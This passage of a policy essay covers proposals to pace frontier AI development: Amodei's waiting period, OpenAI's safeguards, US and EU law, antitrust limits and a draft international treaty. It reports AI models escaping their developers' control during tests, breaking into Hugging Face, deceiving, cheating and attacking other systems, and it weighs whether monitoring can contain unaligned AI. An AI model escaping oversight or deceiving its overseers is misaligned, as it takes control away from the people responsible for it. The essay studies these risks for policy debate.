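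Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. They want many separate defences, so that no single failure is disastrous. Their best evidence comes from computer security. Fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails, have for years found security flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them too, and had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. Companies also paid outsiders to report flaws and learned to issue repairs faster. This took time, and for a while fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the move to AI-assisted hacking to be rough as well, particularly for schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, and want governments to pay for defences there now.

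They apply the same approach to biological weapons. AI may supply information, but an attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialized equipment and acquire practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps against attackers whether or not they use AI. In a 2026 paper for RAND, an American research organization, Brian Jackson argues that managing risk well would give a country a competitive advantage, because the value it gets from AI will depend on how much of the benefit remains after accidents, misuse and disruption.

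The comparison with fuzzers is limited because a company can repair software after an attack, but nobody can undo a pandemic. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience requires legislation, money, early warning systems and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government has a poor record at all of this. They suspect this is why restrictions on a few companies look attractive, since the president can impose them alone. Their case for ordinary institutions depends on those institutions working better than they do now.

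Several of Kapoor and Narayanan's objections also apply less to pacing than to nonproliferation. A law requiring every frontier developer to wait before using a new model to build the next would give defenders time to prepare, without restricting which companies may compete or banning open-weight models. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this point. They rank voluntary testing before release low on their scale of extraordinary measures and say that, done well, it could give defenders a head start. Enforcing a mandatory wait would still require new powers over private research, so their concern about escalation would remain.

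### Danger before adoption

Slow adoption protects people only from harms that arrive through adoption. A system that escaped its developer's control would not need customers, nor would a developer that used its own system to gain power over others. The 2025 guide says that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but the Anthropic and OpenAI models that entered outside systems in 2026 did so during tests. If a test with internet access counts as deployment, the guide's statement could still be true, but it would no longer be reassuring, because such a deployment can begin the day a model is ready. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organizational adoption, and neither does an AI system acting on its own.

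Recursive self-improvement raises the same difficulty for the speed of progress. A frontier developer invents the method, builds the tool and is the first to use it, so it can pass through all four stages without persuading a hospital or changing a law. Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. He regards recursive self-improvement as the crux and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor gave it so little space.

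They answer that improving a system's design cannot remove limits outside it. In the terms of *Lab vs. Life*, a better algorithm does not supply years of results from roads and hospitals. They also doubt that intelligence gives as much power as the scenario assumes, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams using simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions, which bear on whether an AI system could outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it.

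On safety, they reply that people can control an AI system without first aligning it, for example by monitoring it and restricting its permissions. They write that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and requires no scientific breakthrough. The 2026 incidents count against the claim that control works without alignment, at least as companies now practise control, because OpenAI's controls failed to contain the model that reached Hugging Face. Better engineering might have stopped it, so the incidents don't refute the claim that control is fairly easy and needs no breakthrough. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique on the forum LessWrong, disputes both claims and calls for urgent technical progress on alignment. The incidents involved models that people could still catch and shut down, so they don't show whether the same methods would contain a system much more capable than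 the people monitoring it.

External bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would remake the economy within months of its arrival, but a weaker reason to expect those months to be safe, because the system might need only a network connection and a few willing or deceived helpers to cause a single catastrophe. Resilience measures would help. DNA screening, for example, can stop a dangerous order no matter who places it. But the defences would have to be in place beforehand and cover whatever the system tried.

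Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that their thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They say they would then probably be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly. Kapoor and colleagues want their tests of AI research to give early warning of this. Governments would have to respond in the time the warning left, with institutions that Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe as slow.

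## The case for national laws that limit the pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of competing frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government for help with a problem they did not think their employers could solve alone. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that leading developers may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone together.

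The signatories want the government to back international work on the techniques and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They do not ask for a slowdown, name a rate or propose a law, so people with different views could sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI comments that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary, and would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. The statement shows that many people inside the industry see competition as a real obstacle to caution, but not that they agree on a remedy.

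### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons he became convinced that developers must slow down. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. Second, he was alarmed by the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

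Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because he did not know what researchers would do with the time. Studying the models available then to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do deceive, cheat and attack other systems, so researchers can now study these failures directly. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

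His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since done. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

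In November he turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations that they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a commercial release, an internal deployment or a training run that presents an unacceptable risk to the public.
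3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. A further rule moderates the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

Only the fourth and fifth principles address speed directly. A company that passed every test under the first three could advance as fast as it liked. Amodei wants all five in law because even if most companies operate safely, "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public.

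### How the speed limit would work

Amodei regards recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient, which he considers unremarkable. At the other, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and that successor would build another. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this "full" form and that no company should attempt it. The law therefore has to set a limit somewhere in between, and he suggests a waiting period.

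*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a proposal that would bar developers from using a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime, and the wait itself would not prevent the company from selling the new one. Anthropic's own 14-day version still lets staff use the new model for safety and security work (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). A law would need a similar exemption, because researchers learn about a model largely by using it.

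A "qualified agency" could extend the wait substantially. Amodei lets no one shorten it and does not require the model to pass a test before it ends. If the agency did not extend the wait, the developer could start using the model when it ended, whatever researchers had found. The only protection then would be the agency's other power, under the second principle, to block a dangerous internal deployment.

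A wait of this kind limits how often AI can help build its own successor. If developers must wait 60 days before using a model to build the next one, there can be at most six generations a year, or four with a 90-day wait, even if training becomes almost instantaneous. However, the wait does not limit how much each model improves on the last, so a developer could respond by making fewer, larger jumps.

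Much of the proposal remains undefined. Legislators would need to specify how to measure "significantly greater" and against what baseline. Otherwise, a developer could split a large improvement into many small updates that each avoid the wait. Legislators would also have to decide which uses count as enhancing capabilities, since the same model might write both ordinary company software and training code. It is unclear whether the agency could extend the wait for one worrying model or only for all models.

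There is also disagreement about which event should start the clock. Anthropic counts from the end of training, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start only when the developer releases the model to the public (AdamYedidia 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*). Patel argues that releasing a powerful model is less risky than letting it build its successor, so a company that does not trust its safeguards enough to release a model should not use it to build the next one. He also expects companies to keep their best models to themselves as self-improvement becomes more valuable than sales, and cites a leaked investment letter's estimate that Anthropic accounts for about a third of all use of its Claude models. His rule would give companies a reason to release models, which outsiders could then examine, but also a reason to release them too early. AdamYedidia supports the rule but doubts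 that a trouble-free release would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for self-improvement.

Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has modelled a 60 to 90 day wait that begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. In his model, the wait delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He calls the assumption about incremental improvements generous, and his estimates are very uncertain. He welcomes the wait but would make it longer. In the same model, the six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run, during which other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If these estimates are roughly right, a rule about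 how developers use their models would slow AI development far more than a delay to one training run.

### Pacing and pausing

In a pause, developers stop building more capable models until a set date or until some condition is met, whereas under a speed limit they continue more slowly. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as choosing a speed, which a government could raise when comfortable with security and resilience and lower when not. He considers a pause a blunder if development later resumes from a worse position. He also complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents can attack measures that its supporters do not want, and supporters can promise benefits that might never arrive.

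Amodei's fifth principle could produce something close to a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". Under it, an agency would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A blocked developer would have to stop until its safeguards caught up, which could take years if nobody knew how to build adequate ones. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), Parekh writes that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train.

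In September Amodei had also considered capping the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research. According to Parekh, he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Lifland favours caps. He thinks the government should be able to block models, but that people will inevitably dispute which risks are acceptable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. An agency could check how companies use chips without settling these disputes. But better algorithms get more progress out of the same chips, so the agency would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the pace steady. Thresholds avoid this problem but need a reliable way to measure capability and safety.

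### OpenAI's proposals

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safeguards for three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, OpenAI trains models in environments without an internet connection and automatically halts the work if monitoring detects that a model has got online. It can also stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. These controls address the failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in. They may delay a particular model, but a company that satisfied all of them could still train successors as fast as its chips allowed. OpenAI can also change them without asking a regulator.

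OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, came closer to a speed limit. It proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would become a "safety case", a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the nuclear and aviation industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI. If a regulator could reject the documentation, the requirement would work much like Amodei's fifth principle.

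On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each shared threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but that OpenAI specified neither the first threshold nor what would count as passing. Parekh sees enforcement as the main difference from Amodei's plan, because Altman and Brockman give the government no role. A separate OpenAI policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, combines collective action by developers with "government interventions that shift incentives", but leaves concrete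 proposals on pacing for later.

### What existing law requires

No American or European law sets a maximum rate of AI progress. The closest measures mainly require developers to disclose and manage risks, or invite them to submit models for testing.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers publish a safety framework and reports on new models, and report critical incidents to the state | No limit |
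| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Similar disclosures, with incident reports within 72 hours | No limit |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents | No limit on the rate, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |
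| US executive order of June 2026 | Participation is voluntary | The government reviews the national security risks of advanced models for up to 30 days before release | Can delay a release, but not training or internal use |

The compute thresholds in these laws determine which models the rules cover, but they do not limit the pace of development. SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. A developer may train a model with a hundred times the threshold compute, provided that it meets the same obligations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its Californian and European obligations, depends on such thresholds.

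SB 53 could make some voluntary limits enforceable. It allows California to fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published safety framework. A company that wrote a waiting period into its framework would have a legal duty to observe it. But the company could later remove the waiting period by publishing the change with a justification, so competitors could not rely on it for long.

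The June order is weaker because companies can decline to take part. President Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May, saying he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). The White House stressed that the government would not oversee all new models. Amodei responded that testing should be mandatory and should cover automated research as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The order's review also comes at a different point from Amodei's proposed wait, because it happens before a model's public release, while recursive self-improvement takes place inside the company, perhaps months earlier.

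### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to limit the pace by contract among themselves. In September Altman told OpenAI staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is a classic example, because customers get less and often pay more. Companies that jointly delayed better models would be restricting what their customers could buy.

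A good motive does not by itself protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support. Each company is still allowed to slow down on its own, and companies are allowed to jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all.

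On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, so the plaintiffs will probably need more evidence. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because American law lets private plaintiffs who win such cases recover three times their losses.

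Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance. Guidance could reassure companies that want to share test methods or warn each other about incidents. It would be less reassuring to companies that want to agree on the pace of development, because courts do not have to follow an agency's guidance and private plaintiffs could still sue. A statute that imposed the same limit on everyone would largely avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of keeping an agreement with its rivals. This argument for legislation holds even if every company wants to slow down.

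### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, as Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg*. Leading developers can afford testing, audits and embedded evaluators, but newcomers may not be able to, and requiring a licence to train could keep them out altogether. The timing of Anthropic's warnings has also attracted suspicion. Scientific American noted that the company's earlier call for the option to pause came days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics saw business strategy in such pronouncements.

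Parekh reports that Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Most start-ups would therefore face no new costs, which partly answers the charge that a speed limit protects incumbents. Whether it would protect them also depends partly on how the law defines "significantly greater capabilities", and nobody has written that definition. If it were relative to the best existing models, the waiting period would hold back the leader most, because a company that was catching up would not have to wait. If it were a fixed level of capability, newcomers would have to wait too, after the leaders had already passed that level without waiting.

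The best evidence for the charge is a draft bill that Anthropic gave to congressional offices and *Politico* published in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in Congress in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, so they could compete for business by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The draft would require the court to consider the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of allowing it. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated research.

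After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become policy language. Mowshowitz (2026) rejects this excuse in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, because lawmakers treat a circulated bill as a statement of what its sponsor is asking for. The November essay goes much further than the draft and would let the government block training. But an essay commits Anthropic to less than a bill does, so the revised text will be a better test of what the company is prepared to accept.

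Fear of the government may explain the draft just as well as commercial interest does. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch", and the company has been in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute considers the June order a step in the right direction and welcomes that it is voluntary, but he worries that it leaves unclear how officials will choose which models to review. The order gives the director of the National Security Agency the leading role in that choice, and Londoño warns that the government could "weaponize" this discretion against companies it is clashing with. Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. More procedure makes abuse harder but also slows emergency decisions, and in a fast takeoff a court case could outlast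 the period in which blocking the model would help.

### Federal and state law

Congress could pass a federal AI law that sets a minimum states may exceed, or one that overrides state laws, which is called preemption. Supporters of preemption want one national standard because a developer trains a model once for the whole country, so conflicting rules would be costly and the strictest large state might in effect regulate everyone. Trump has signed an order to curtail state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act would replace state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic's October draft would have done the same and prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

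Amodei now argues that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. He would accept national rules for ordinary questions such as deepfakes or content labels, but on frontier safety he would let Congress override state rules only on the specific matters the federal law already covers. Overriding state laws is especially risky when technology is changing quickly, because if no agency could update the federal law, any stronger rule would have to wait for another act of Congress. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of the AI policy organization AVERI, who says a federal regime that displaces state safety laws must at least be able to evolve.

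For now, new rules are more likely to come from the states than from the federal government. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University whom Stanton interviewed, expects the administration to veto it. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction.

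A national law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei would protect the American lead with export controls and tighter security around models. But he wants an extra year or two for alignment research and thinks American companies lead by six to twelve months, so the United States would use up its lead unless those measures lengthened it. Lifland believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, and that this would probably require an agreement with China.

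## The case for a binding international agreement

A national pacing law slows only the developers in that country's jurisdiction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, developers in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Advocates of a treaty conclude that a limit has to cover every country, since a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten people everywhere, regardless of where it was developed.

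Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, also find national law insufficient. They consider national standards promising for governing how AI is deployed but less workable for governing how it is developed when developers are racing. A government can stop a foreign company from selling an unsafe model to its citizens but has much less power over a model the company trains and uses at home. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside the company, where foreign regulators have the least influence.

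The six-month estimate reflects how far Chinese models trailed American ones in 2025. It doesn't show how soon anyone would reach superintelligence, because nobody knows how far the most advanced models are from it. Chinese developers might also progress more slowly without new American models to learn from. A national law could therefore gain more time than the estimate suggests, though probably not the decades that Scher and colleagues think may be necessary.

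### A draft treaty to halt development

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that Yudkowsky co-founded, want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. They note that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI outperformed people at every task. Nuclear regulators demand strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely.

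These percentages are guesses, because nobody has observed a superintelligence. The argument for a halt instead of a speed limit depends more on the claim that nobody, including regulators, can yet align such a system. An agency that can't tell whether a system is safe has no sound basis for licensing it. Amodei, who thinks careful development can make the risks very small, has more reason to trust an agency that tests models and blocks the bad ones.

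Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. The council would act only by consensus. Other countries would join for security and for access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. Because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but has an awkward diplomatic position, Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections without becoming a party to the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

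Each member would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its borders from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The limits apply to training compute because inspectors can estimate it before a run starts, whereas nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities.

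| Activity | Size of training run, in operations | Rule | Time needed by 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Over 10^24 | Ban | 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model | Over 10^23 | Ban | 10 weeks |
| Any smaller run | Over 10^22 | Advance report and approval by inspectors | 1 week |
| Any run | Up to 10^22 | No restriction on size | Under 1 week |

The last column shows why the draft would also require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. One H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses, so 16 of them running at full speed would need two years to reach the highest limit. At half that speed, which is more realistic, they would need four. The rule does less to enforce the lower limits. Even at half speed, a hidden cluster of the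 permitted size could exceed the limit on further training in five months, so governments would have to discover it by other means.

The draft's highest limit is a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold. Those laws impose duties on developers who carry out large training runs, while the draft would forbid such runs. By 2025, companies had already trained models above the limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24. Under the draft, people could keep using existing models, but developers would need an exemption to train new ones at that scale.

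For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer would give the Technical Body access to its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list, and the Technical Body could suspend it if the model showed worrying abilities. These rules assume that governments can locate the chips and tell what they are being used for, which is a separate technical question.

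### Research, enforcement and the end of the halt

Limits on chips would gradually fail if researchers kept finding more efficient ways to use the chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 operations would achieve what now takes 10^24. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. One study found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven.

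The draft therefore prohibits some research as well as large training runs. It would cover work that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, while allowing self-driving cars, medicine and other narrow uses. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Monitoring these people will no longer be enough if AI systems can do the same work.

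Members would use diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans to respond to a country that broke the rules or did not join. They would also deny non-members AI chips and the equipment to make them. If a dangerous project continued, members could disrupt it by other means. Some strategists favour a similar approach, deterrence by sabotage, without a treaty. The draft includes a process for settling disputes first, to reduce the need for such action.

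Scher and colleagues model parts of their proposed agreement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea, a former member, also acquired them. The treaty survived these failures and probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been. Scher and colleagues regard a single superintelligence as comparable to a mass nuclear exchange, so they want an agreement that prevents even one failure. It would therefore require members to help stop projects outside the coalition, or at least not to obstruct others who did.

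The halt has no end date. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in their field and agreed on methods that work for superintelligence, and once strong controls against misuse and proliferation were in place. Development might then resume in one globally monitored project. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, but each added condition would give someone another reason to keep the restrictions. The draft does not specify how much agreement among scientists would be enough.

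### What the drafters doubt

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They hope that leaders will find it once they understand the danger. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and then adding restrictions in stages, which is how arms control has usually developed. But they also think that delay makes monitoring harder as chips spread and governments acquire reasons to build secret facilities. A staged approach therefore suits a slow takeoff much better than a fast one.

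They are also unsure that the agreement would last. A government might run a secret project, or a country outside the coalition might start one. Leaders who suspected this would have to weigh the chance that someone else was about to succeed against the danger of abandoning the agreement and racing. Suspicion alone could end the halt, even if every member was complying.

Letting countries keep their chips adds to this problem, because a country that withdrew could resume training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would delay that country by perhaps a decade or more, giving others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose to let countries keep their chips to preserve the benefits of existing AI and make agreement more likely.

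Another weakness, which has become more serious with progress since 2025, is that the draft restricts training but mostly leaves people free to run existing models. Scher and colleagues warn that this approach works only if the halt begins before anyone has trained a system that is dangerous to run or can substantially automate AI research. By September 2026, Amodei attributed faster progress mainly to AI's work on its own successors. If current models can already automate that much research, a treaty signed now would also have to control how people use them, which the drafters say would require more invasive measures.

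Some people who accept the danger would prefer a shorter halt, during which AI systems could do much of the alignment research. Bostrom's brief pause before full deployment is one version of this idea. Scher and colleagues grant that even five years might reduce the risk substantially. But they doubt that early systems could solve alignment quickly, and they think more capable ones might be unsafe to use for it. They want an agreement that can last for decades because leaders could end a long halt early but might struggle to extend a short one once companies expected it to finish.

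### Other designs for an international body

An international body could also control less than the MIRI draft does, or control different things. Lewis Ho and colleagues' *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an organization that would set safety standards and could monitor whether countries follow them. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the IAEA's monitoring applies largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything similarly invasive. AI makes this harder because inspecting something that depends on secrecy, such as a cyberweapon, can destroy its value, whereas a shell still works after an inspector has counted it.

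Certification would expose fewer national secrets. Robert Trager and colleagues propose in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organization certify countries' regulation instead of inspecting each company. Members would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries, giving governments a commercial reason to regulate well. The proposal covers only civilian AI, not military programmes. An import ban would also do little to restrain a developer that kept its best model for its own research, unless members also denied chips to the developer's country.

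Ho and colleagues also discuss a joint research project, which would give safety researchers from many countries computing power and access to advanced models. It would not restrict anybody, so governments could agree to it more easily than to inspections. The project might produce the alignment methods that would allow a halt to end. But it would not slow companies in the meantime, and it could draw safety researchers away from the developers that need them.

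The most far-reaching option is an international monopoly, which would give one organization control of the most advanced AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this would need less invasive monitoring than supervising development in every country, but could weaken national sovereignty. Many scholars and officials wanted the same for nuclear technology in the 1940s. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

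Emery-Xu and colleagues find a strong precedent for only one multilateral approach, which combines nonproliferation with norms about use. States that already have the technology keep it, agree on how they may use it, and stop others from getting it. This might keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but it would leave the leading developers free to race. A treaty on takeoff would have to restrict the leaders themselves, and Emery-Xu and colleagues know of no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

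The precedents in the MIRI draft do not overcome this difficulty. A 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but both countries kept enormous arsenals. Governments banned blinding laser weapons when their armies had plenty of other weapons. Superintelligence might have no substitute, since its owner could gain an advantage in almost everything. Scher and colleagues say their precedents show that such mechanisms are politically possible, but accept that this does not guarantee they would work here. Their case depends on leaders seeing superintelligence as a danger to its owner too, which would make it less attractive than an ordinary weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to tell whether nonproliferation, verified limits or a monopoly is most feasible.

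### Could the enforcers abuse their power?

A body able to stop AI development everywhere would know where the world's advanced chips were, see developers' code and data, and decide who could train large models. The governments behind it could spy on competitors, favour their own companies or harass researchers under the pretext of safety. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that national licensing would concentrate power in this way. Abuse of a global system would be worse, because a researcher or company could not escape it by moving abroad.

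Scher and colleagues agree that governments could misuse chip monitoring and the tracking of researchers, but they argue that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight and few ways to remove them. A halt would give societies time to decide who should have that control. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

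The proposed safeguards are shared control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. Either member of the Executive Council could veto the Technical Body's decisions, and the council could dismiss its director. The director could change a limit alone in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from a site. Member countries would give the Technical Body's staff only supervised access to data, with closer logging for more sensitive data.

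These rules protect the United States and China from each other better than they protect everyone else. Other members would have no vote on the initial council, though the same restrictions would apply to their companies and researchers. The Technical Body could exempt activities that its director considered safe, even above the highest training limit. The voting rules would not stop the two governments from using such exemptions for their own projects while holding other countries back. Enlarging the council would make this harder, but each new member with a veto would also make it harder for the council to act.

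A veto could also shield a violator. The council would approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a suspected site, and its proactive decisions require consensus. Read literally, the draft would let either government block an inspection of its own territory. Each country would remain free to gather intelligence independently, which partly compensates for this.

Whether the treaty's powers are worth their danger depends on how close superintelligence is. If it is a few years away, the alternative to a halt may well be a few people with unchecked power. But people could live under intrusive monitoring for decades to prevent a distant threat if superintelligence is many decades away. Scher and colleagues also compare their treaty with a world of minimal oversight. The treaty would be harder to justify against Amodei's proposed law, which includes outside evaluators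 and lets a government block training, although that law would still leave a single company or government in control of whatever it built.

### Support and diplomacy

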